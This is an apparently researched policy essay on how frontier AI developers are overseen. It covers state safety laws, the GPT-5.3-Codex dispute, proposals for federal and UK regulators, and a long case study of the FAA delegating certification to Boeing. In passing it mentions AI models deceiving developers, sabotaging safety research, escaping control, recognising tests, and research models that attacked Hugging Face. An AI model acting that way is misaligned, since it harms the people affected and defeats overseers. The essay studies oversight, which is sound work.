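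Illinois kept the audit requirement in the AI safety law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The whistleblower rules start on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit start only in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Models may have changed a great deal by the time the first auditor finishes.

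None of OpenAI's four embedded assessors checks whether the company keeps its own promises, a gap the Illinois auditor would partly fill. But the auditor would measure each developer against standards the developer wrote itself, so a developer could pass with a framework that commits it to little.

### A standard the company can lower

All three state laws share this weakness. Under SB 53, a developer may weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore change a rule and release a model weeks before it discloses or explains the change.

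Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and the law does not appear to have prevented it from doing so. OpenAI promises less on several points in its legal-compliance framework of May 2026 than in its *Preparedness Framework*. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, described SB 53 as requiring companies to adopt a safety plan of their choice, change it as needed, and not violate it or lie about it.

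#### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of the law, SB 53, came after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It was a coding model, and the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* links that rating to safeguards against a misaligned model, such as one that deceives its developers or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without those safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

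OpenAI answered that the framework required these safeguards only when a High cyber rating came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. It believed the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company had no definitive test for this, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

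The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already scored higher than any other model on tests of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the relevant documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's reading has some logic, because a model that can't work alone for long has less opportunity to do harm. The timing is harder to defend, because the company clarified its rule in the same document that announced the release, so nobody outside could object to the new reading beforehand. The case also shows a difficulty for a state that relies on a company's safety unit. The advisory group has the final say on whether the framework covers an unclear case, so a prosecutor would have had to persuade a court that OpenAI's experts had misread the company's own rules.

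The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly put the same safeguards in place. Models other than GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the attack, so it doesn't settle the argument about that model, but it did make the danger that the disputed rule addresses look much less theoretical.

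#### The case for leaving the standard open

The usual defence of these laws is that legislators don't yet know what to require. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes a dilemma in which early rules may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. It lets companies design their own risk management and gives officials some means of checking what they say. One of the report's contributors has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third now works at the Californian office that receives the companies' reports.

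Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, made a similar case in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), before any of these laws existed. He compared safety frameworks to the first version of a software product, which a company releases early and improves as it finds faults. He thought research alone might take decades to produce mature standards. He therefore argued that critics should worry less about a framework's lack of rigour and more about how often the company revises it and whether it resolves open questions.

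The defence is convincing for technical thresholds, such as the 10²⁶ training operations in SB 53, but much less so for governance. Rules on whether somebody outside the research department may pause a test, or whether the board is told about overrides, don't depend on how the latest model works. The European Code sets expectations about roles and resources without setting any test scores, and those provisions should go out of date slowly.

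Karnofsky's argument supports relaxing a framework as well as tightening it, and a company under commercial pressure will be more eager to relax it. A state could ask for public notice before a company weakens a rule and let it strengthen one immediately. It could also have someone judge whether the framework is adequate, as a House discussion draft from June 2026 does. Large developers would have to hire licensed verifiers to check that they follow their frameworks and that the frameworks are adequate, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the draft's sponsors. The verifiers could lose their licences for a lack of independence, but nobody could sue them over losses caused by a model they had approved.

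### Enforcement so far

California does not appear to have publicly imposed any penalty under SB 53 as of early December 2026. When the state sued OpenAI in November, it brought two claims, one for unfair competition and one for public nuisance. The unfair competition law also covers "unlawful" practices, so the state might still use a breach of SB 53 in the case.

The state may be using older laws partly because a nuisance claim doesn't depend on what a company promised. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, and a court can consider that argument whatever OpenAI's framework says. The available remedies are also wider. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists court orders to change the company's practices, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court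 counted each of 80 incidents once, the two named defendants would owe only $400,000 in total, so the orders and the surrender of profits matter far more.

One of those defendants is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose board committee oversees safety, so the state is suing the overseer as well as the company. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

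California also has a financial interest in the companies it regulates. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and this investment helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The attorney general still sued OpenAI, but a future attorney general might hesitate to sue a company that contributes so much to the state's finances.

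### Who would have the last word

None of the three state laws lets an official block a release. The European Commission can demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model. The US federal government used a cruder method in June 2026, when it placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls days after their launch. Researchers at Amazon had got around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious this was but had to switch off both models worldwide. The shutdown lasted 19 days (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

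After that, even the companies wanted a more orderly process. The main proposals differ over who could finally stop a model.

| Proposal | Who would have the last word | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, July | An industry-funded standards body, once its tests became compulsory | Several chief executives support it |
| Dario Amodei, June | A federal agency; in Anthropic's later draft bill, a federal judge | Anthropic has shared the draft with members of Congress |
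| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, November | Not stated; federal examiners would verify safeguards | A short policy outline |
| *Guardrails for Growth*, 18 November | A British regulator, within limits that ministers set | A parliamentary committee's recommendation |

#### A body that the industry pays for

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. AI developers would fund it, and most of its board would be independent. At first, developers would volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

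The body could pay industry salaries and hire people who understand the models. Thirty days is short but workable, since SecureBio took 18 days to test one model for one kind of danger. The leaders of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea, according to TechCentral.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, objects that voluntary compliance turns a standard into a suggestion, and points out that comparable international bodies in finance worked because breaking their rules carried real penalties. TechCentral adds that Hassabis doesn't explain how the body would make Chinese developers submit their models or how it would resist pressure from the White House. The body would also test models just before release, so it would have done nothing about the research models that attacked Hugging Face.

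#### An agency that can say no

Amodei argued in June for a federal agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, that would have the legal power to block unsafe models. The agency wouldn't depend on the industry's consent. But an administration could misuse it against a company it disliked, and the June shutdown made that fear understandable.

Anthropic's later draft bill largely addresses this worry. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The government would have to show that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of damage above $1 billion or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

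Those conditions protect companies better than they protect the public. The Hugging Face attack would probably not have met them, and a model running inside a company could do its damage before a judge had read the papers. A bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July would let the commerce secretary directly suspend or restrict development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The secretary could act faster than a court, but the power would also be easier to abuse.

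Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, which carries a risk that the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) identified in its review of a blueprint OpenAI published in June. If Congress overrides state laws first and the federal tests and assessors take years to build, there will be a period with neither state laws nor federal testing. The institute noted that experts haven't agreed on how to measure loss of control or AI that improves itself, and that OpenAI's blueprint would leave a federal centre to work this out with the companies it would be assessing.

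#### Examiners inside the company

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned document, proposes that the government define hazard levels for AI and require safeguards at each, as it does for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle germs. Teams of federal examiners would then work inside the leading developers, with full access to facilities and models, and check the safeguards as the companies built them.

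This would directly address the problem of companies writing their own standards. On-site examiners might also have asked in July why nobody was monitoring a hacking test, but the document doesn't specify whether the examiners could stop such a test or only report it.

In banking, which the document takes as a model, supervisors saw many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems but didn't make the bank fix them. When it failed in March 2023, they had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. Examiners who spend years inside one company can also come to share its outlook, but rotating them means losing expertise.

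Another difficulty is the document's six-month deadline for agencies to publish a scale covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Developers have spent three years on their own thresholds and still disagree about what the terms mean. A rushed scale might have to rely on benchmarks that are already becoming too easy for models.

#### A regulator answerable to Parliament

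In *Guardrails for Growth*, a House of Commons committee identified ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to examine models or halt unsafe development. The committee proposes separating three jobs that American proposals often combine. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, the AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the regulator could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services.

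Letting ministers decide what risk is acceptable is sound in principle, because voters can remove ministers but not a company's safety officer. The powers over training and testing would also cover the stage at which the Hugging Face attack happened.

The main difficulty is that most frontier developers train their models outside Britain. A British regulator could keep a model out of the country, but it would struggle to pause a test in San Francisco. In *AI & Human Rights*, the lawyers Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) raise other doubts about a similar plan from a different parliamentary committee. They warn that a single regulator for every sector may lack specialist knowledge and impose the same rules on very different uses. That criticism applies less to a regulator concerned only with the most dangerous models. They also note that developers keep updating a model after release. This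 problem applies fully to the narrower regulator, because the version in use may differ from the one it approved a month earlier.

#### Rules that suit the largest companies

Critics of nearly all these plans suspect they will protect the leading companies, partly because compliance takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Compliance costs of $5 million a year would be 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. The state laws reduce this disadvantage by exempting companies with revenue below $500 million from their heaviest duties, and Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities.

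The argument is stronger when it concerns who writes the rules. In June President Trump ordered officials to develop a framework under which developers would give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. The White House kept the framework secret. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the big companies had read it, while open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use, were largely left out. Small companies that haven't seen the framework can't prepare for the review as their larger rivals can.

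De Mooy suggests that, for AI, the government publish the technical thresholds that trigger a review and keep its assessment methods classified, as it has done successfully for decades with export controls. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* favors voluntary federal standards, which officials can revise easily and companies are usually keen to adopt. But voluntary standards are least effective when a company strongly wants to ignore them.

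Anthropic and OpenAI stayed out of the tech lobby's campaign against the Illinois audit requirement. They may have wanted stronger safety rules, or they may have seen that they could afford an auditor more easily than their competitors could. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, praised the Illinois law as part of an emerging national standard but argued that states shouldn't carry out highly technical reviews. That would leave those reviews to a federal system that Congress hasn't yet created.

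All of these bodies would also need people who understand frontier models, and most such people already work for the developers. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs now go straight into the private sector, which pays far more than universities can. A regulator can raise salaries or borrow experts, but for some years it would probably depend on the developers' staff to explain what it was examining.

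## When employees act for the regulator: Boeing and the US aviation authority

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, has relied on manufacturers' own staff for more than 50 years. Under its current scheme, Organization Designation Authorization, a unit of Boeing employees checks the company's aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays them, but their approvals count as the agency's.

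No AI developer's safety unit acts for a regulator as some Boeing employees do. A government that wanted to create such a role could learn a lot from Boeing's experience, including from two crashes that killed 346 people. Both involved the 737 MAX, an airliner certified under this scheme.

### How the scheme works

A federal statute allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate certification work to qualified private people. Under a later statute, the U.S. Code's *Organization designation authorizations*, the FAA must require a procedures manual from every company that holds an authorization. Most of the working rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Organization Designation Authorization*.

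| Stage | What the company does | What the FAA does |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Lists the functions it wants and shows that it has the staff, facilities and experience | Grants the authorization only if it sees a need to delegate |
| Procedures manual | Describes the unit's functions, limits, positions, training and contacts with the FAA | Approves the manual before work starts, and most later changes |
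| Unit | Provides at least one administrator and enough qualified staff | Checks that the company meets the requirements |
| Findings | Unit members decide whether a design or aircraft meets the rules, and may issue some certificates | Reserves certain findings, which it must make before a member can issue the certificate |
| Supervision | Keeps records, audits the unit and reports unsafe conditions | Inspects anything connected with the work, at any time and for any reason |
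| Withdrawal | Hands over its records | Suspends or ends the authorization for any reason |

The FAA itself issues a type certificate, which confirms that a design meets the safety rules, though unit members may do most of the checking. In October 2026, for example, the FAA approved the design of the 737 MAX 10 after pausing the process over a software fault and then deciding that the fault was not a safety concern, according to Asianet Newsable's *FAA Clears Boeing's MAX 10 After Long Wait* (2026). The FAA can let the unit issue airworthiness certificates, each of which confirms that one finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to operate.

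The regulation also protects the unit's position inside the company. The company must give members enough authority to do the work and must prevent other duties or other people from interfering with it. According to *Organization Designation Authorization*, an overview by the law firm Adams and Reese, the unit's administrator needs a post with the authority to act in the FAA's interest. Anyone who manages unit members in any capacity must read the company's memorandum of understanding with the FAA.

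If a reorganisation might affect the unit's ability to perform a function, members must stop performing that function until the FAA approves the change. No AI developer faces a rule like this. The public first learned from a newspaper that OpenAI had divided up the work of its Preparedness team in July 2026.

### Why the FAA delegates, and how much

The FAA could not hire enough engineers to check Boeing's work itself. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026) reports roughly 400 certification engineers at the FAA and at least 40,000 engineers at Boeing. The people who designed a system also usually understand it best.

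The other reason was efficiency, since supervising organisations takes the FAA less effort than supervising many individuals. *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), from the aviation trade association NATA, still quotes this reason. Until 2005 the FAA mostly appointed individual engineers, each of whom dealt with a named contact at the agency. The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2004) proposed letting organisations approve more things under standard procedures. The new scheme let experienced companies such as Boeing appoint their own unit members with very little FAA involvement.

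By 2018, four American manufacturers were approving about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members. The FAA office that supervised them had 42 to 45 staff, including 23 or 24 engineers, so each engineer had more than 60 members to supervise. Even an engineer who spent 1,800 hours a year only on supervision would have had less than 30 hours for each member, and these engineers also had their own certification work.

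### What the FAA didn't know about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some critical situations. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the pilots lost control. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way the following March.

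The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces how the software got through the FAA's certification process. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but an international team of aviation authorities reached many of the same conclusions.

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The international team found that the FAA at first kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents but later delegated those too. The agency had meant the delegation scheme for familiar, low-risk designs, but MCAS was a new system that could move the aircraft without a command from the pilot.

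Boeing's unit members knew several things about MCAS that the FAA did not. In 2013, Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a unit member approved. Boeing later told the committee that its staff had simply agreed to keep the name MCAS. But the same record shows that they used that name internally and the other description externally.

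In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power over the aircraft without telling the FAA office that supervised the unit. Around the same time, FAA staff responsible for pilot training allowed Boeing to remove MCAS from the flight manual. Neither group learned about the redesign until after the first crash. In June 2016 a unit member asked about repeated MCAS activation, which had given a test pilot trouble. Boeing concluded that this broke no requirement and made minor adjustments, and nobody told the FAA about the concern.

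The most serious omission concerned a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Several unit members knew about this between 2015 and 2018, but none told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it.

The test didn't break a rule, but it undermined Boeing's assumption that pilots would react quickly. Unit members who thought their job was to check the aircraft against the requirements could not report it and still believe they had done the job properly. A safety case should require people to report any evidence against a written assumption, and that duty would have covered the test.

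The scheme also made it hard for members to raise concerns informally, because Boeing's managers and advisers stood between them and the FAA's experts, partly to reduce the number of questions the agency received. The international team found that this prevented members from discussing problems freely with the FAA. It also thought that if FAA specialists had known the details, they would probably have seen that MCAS could overpower the other controls, which is plausible but not certain.

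The FAA also made mistakes in decisions it had not delegated. The committee found that senior FAA managers had overruled the agency's specialists in Boeing's favour, once over the 737 MAX's rudder cables and once over lightning protection on the 787, a larger airliner. A regulator can therefore give way to a company even on decisions it makes itself.

### Pressure on unit members

Unit members depended on Boeing for their salaries and promotions. Boeing surveyed them in November 2016, at the height of the work on the 737 MAX. Of those who replied, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The two managers who ran the 737 MAX programme later told investigators that they knew about the survey, but they dismissed the idea that undue pressure was a significant problem.

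The FAA also had problems. A contractor surveyed all 7,147 people in its safety organisation between October 2019 and February 2020, and 1,814 replied. Of these, 43% thought the FAA did not delegate certification work appropriately, and 49% said they didn't report safety concerns because they believed nobody would address them. However, 71% thought their immediate manager supported safety.

Only a quarter of the staff answered, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to answer. The 43% amounts to about 780 people. The true share could be anywhere from 11%, if everyone who didn't answer was content with delegation, to 86%, if none of them were. The survey is good evidence that hundreds of the regulator's own safety staff had doubts, but it doesn't reliably show how common those doubts were.

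A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that the older one gave engineers a personal reason to resist pressure, because they knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would. The new scheme weakened this incentive by shifting much of the FAA's relationship with individual engineers to the company. The FAA could still remove a member, but it rarely did. One removal under the older system took more than three years.

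The FAA had noticed the conflict of interest before the crashes. In December 2015, Boeing settled a series of the agency's investigations by paying $12 million and agreeing, among other things, that the two most senior people in its unit would not advocate for the company. The payment was about 0.015% of the more than $80 billion in gross profit Boeing made over the period when most of the violations occurred.

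### The accident record

Defenders of delegation can point to the safety record of US airlines, which had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018 while operating more than 10 million flights a year. In August 2018 the FAA reported that deaths per 100 million passengers had fallen by 95% in 20 years. Delegation grew over much of this time, so it evidently didn't stop flying from becoming safer. It may have helped by freeing the FAA's specialists to work on the hardest problems.

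A count of deaths on American airlines leaves out the most important failure, the two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the aircraft, but the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian.

It's also difficult to tell how much of the improvement came from delegation. Better engines, pilot training, air traffic control and incident reporting all made flying safer over the same decades. Aviation authorities around the world delegate too, so there is no obvious country to compare with. Most of the aircraft that American airlines flew between 2010 and 2018 had designs the FAA approved before the current scheme was fully in place in 2009, so their safety is better evidence about the older system of individual appointments than about the current one.

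A low average accident rate can also hide one dangerous design. The 737 MAX had two fatal crashes within two years of its first passenger flight. The committee thought the good safety record had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent, and that they had come to equate compliance with safety.

### Repairs since 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, and two of its rules respond directly to MCAS. The first requires airliner manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that move the aircraft without a command from the pilot. The second restricts the delegation of new safety-critical features until the FAA has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

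The FAA must now approve new unit members at airliner manufacturers, and it is illegal for supervisors at those companies to interfere with members' work. The FAA's current instructions for supervising the scheme, *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025), include measures against interference and explicitly allow members to speak to the FAA, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Refines Aircraft Safety Approval Handbook*.

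The act also required a standard for safety management systems, which are routine procedures for finding and reducing hazards. Boeing had already promised to adopt such a system in its 2015 settlement. According to a Senate Commerce Committee statement, the industry still needed a system "with teeth".

#### The expert panel

The same law set up a panel of experts to examine how the scheme worked at Boeing and other manufacturers. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, held over 250 interviews and used seven surveys. Its report to the FAA, published in February 2024, contained 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The panel described a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other staff over safety. Unit members were among those who doubted they could report a problem without retaliation. Koenig (2024) adds that safety training and procedures changed so often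 that employees were confused.

By then Boeing had reorganised the management of its unit, and the panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for interference. But managers could still punish a member through salary decisions and the rankings that determine whom to lay off temporarily, according to a summary in Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024). Anyone writing a safety unit's mandate should close this gap, because a manager can use a pay review to punish somebody without mentioning the decision that caused offence.

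The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations. *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (FAA, 2024) lists 44 for Boeing, seven for the agency and two for both.

Pressure on the unit continued after the 2020 law. Between September 2023 and February 2024, a Boeing employee outside the unit pressed a member to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The member had already found that the aircraft did not meet the standards. The FAA discovered this and included it in a $3.1 million fine, the maximum the law allowed, which Boeing paid in January 2026. Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026) quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal as objecting that Boeing can easily absorb such fines as a cost of doing business.

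#### Taking authority away and giving it back

| Date | Who issues airworthiness certificates |
|---|---|
| 26 November 2019 | The FAA takes over for all new 737 MAX aircraft |
| 15 February 2022 | The FAA takes over for all new 787s |
| 29 September 2025 | Boeing and the FAA issue them in alternating weeks, for some aircraft of both types |
| 20 July 2026 | Boeing issues them for all aircraft of both types |

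Taking away Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates did not solve its production problems. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX over Oregon because four bolts had been missing when Boeing delivered it. The FAA was issuing every airworthiness certificate for the 737 MAX at the time, so its own inspectors had passed the aircraft. An inspector looking at a finished aircraft can't easily find a bolt missing behind a panel. The agency then grounded 171 aircraft and limited 737 MAX production to 38 a month until October 2025. These restrictions gave Boeing a much stronger reason to improve than a fine did.

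The FAA had already tried to return some authority to Boeing in August 2023. The Transportation Department's inspector general, who audits the FAA, later found that officials had used no objective criteria for the decision, according to View from the Wing. Problems in 737 inspections were increasing, and the decision on the 787 was based on only three inspections.

The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that the agency's processes were "not effective". Anchorage Daily News' *FAA's failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (2024) reports that the inspector general's 16 recommendations addressed issues including the FAA's failure to show how it would resolve unit members' allegations of undue pressure. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) found that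 Boeing let some production staff inspect their own work. The FAA acknowledged that this looked like a conflict of interest.

The second attempt was much better designed. When the FAA (2025) announced that it and Boeing would issue certificates in alternating weeks, it said its inspectors would use the time saved to watch earlier stages of production. Alternating also let the agency compare the two, and after eight months the FAA (2026) reported that inspections had found production of comparable quality whoever issued the certificates. It then returned full authority to issue them to Boeing.

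The announcement gave no figures, and Boeing knew throughout that the FAA was comparing the two. The result also covers only the final certificate, not the design decisions that went wrong with MCAS. Still, the arrangement is a sensible way to return a power in stages. The inspector general has since opened another audit of how the FAA supervises manufacturers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

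### Which parts exist in AI

| Feature | In aviation | In frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed technical standards | Present, in detailed federal rules | Missing; developers write their own thresholds |
| A regulator able to repeat the analysis | Partly present; the FAA has the powers but too few people | Partly present; government institutes test some models, mostly by agreement |
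| Personal legal status for unit members | Present | Missing, apart from protection for whistleblowers |
| A countable product | Present | Mostly missing |

#### Standards

Unit members at Boeing apply rules written by the government, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group applies rules written by OpenAI. If a government made the group its official representative, it would mainly be giving the company's own standard the force of law. Dario Amodei has proposed an agency modelled on the FAA, but such an agency would need its own standards before it could safely delegate much.

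Good standards would not be enough on their own. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the 737 MAX had complied with the regulations, but the committee replied that two crashes in under five months proved the regulations were flawed. AI standards will be newer and have more gaps, so a unit acting for the state would need a duty to report anything that might change the regulator's assessment, as well as any breach of a rule.

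#### Repeating the analysis

The FAA has its own engineers and test pilots and can inspect any record. It still missed MCAS, partly because it didn't know what to look for.

An AI regulator could repeat tests more easily than an aviation regulator can. Outsiders can rerun a test on a copy of a model with only computing power and some staff time, whereas the MAX 10 needed thousands of hours of test flights. But a model may recognise that it is being tested. The regulator would also need access to models that the developer uses only internally, which in most places developers currently grant at their own discretion.

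#### Legal status

Safety staff at AI developers have no power to act for the state, and their employer can generally move them to other work. California's law protects some of them if they report a danger.

A legislature could change this without waiting for technical standards. It could require a regulator's consent before a developer appoints or removes the head of its safety unit, let the unit's members contact the regulator confidentially, and make it illegal to interfere with their decisions. Boeing's experience suggests that it should also bar members' line managers from setting their pay or choosing them for layoffs.

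But giving employees official status risks making the regulator overconfident. The FAA had 1,500 representatives inside Boeing and could easily believe that it was well informed. A regulator with representatives inside OpenAI or Anthropic might likewise do less checking of its own, and the public might trust an approval more than it deserved. To avoid this, a government could set a minimum number of its own technical staff for every 100 unit members and forbid further delegation when staffing fell below that ratio.

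#### Something to count

Each aircraft has a serial number and a fixed design, and the FAA can find out how many Boeing has built. A single AI model is much harder to define, because developers update models after release, run several versions internally and change their safeguards separately. OpenAI itself overlooked one version when it shut down its research models after the Hugging Face attack.

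Counting also allows a comparison of the unit's decisions with the regulator's. Suppose Boeing and the FAA each certified 200 aircraft during the alternating weeks, and later checks found no serious missed defect in any of Boeing's. By the arithmetic that applies to clean test results, Boeing's true rate of serious missed defects could still be as high as 1.5%. A developer that released ten models a year would need 40 years to produce the 400 releases for the same comparison, and the last model would have very little in common with the first.

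A safety unit may check thousands of test runs a year to confirm that monitoring was on, that the model had no route to the internet and that somebody had approved the test. A regulator could define these findings fairly precisely, let unit members make them on its behalf and recheck a random sample from the logs. The regulator has no comparable way to check a judgement that a new model is safe enough to release, so delegating that judgement as well would be much riskier.
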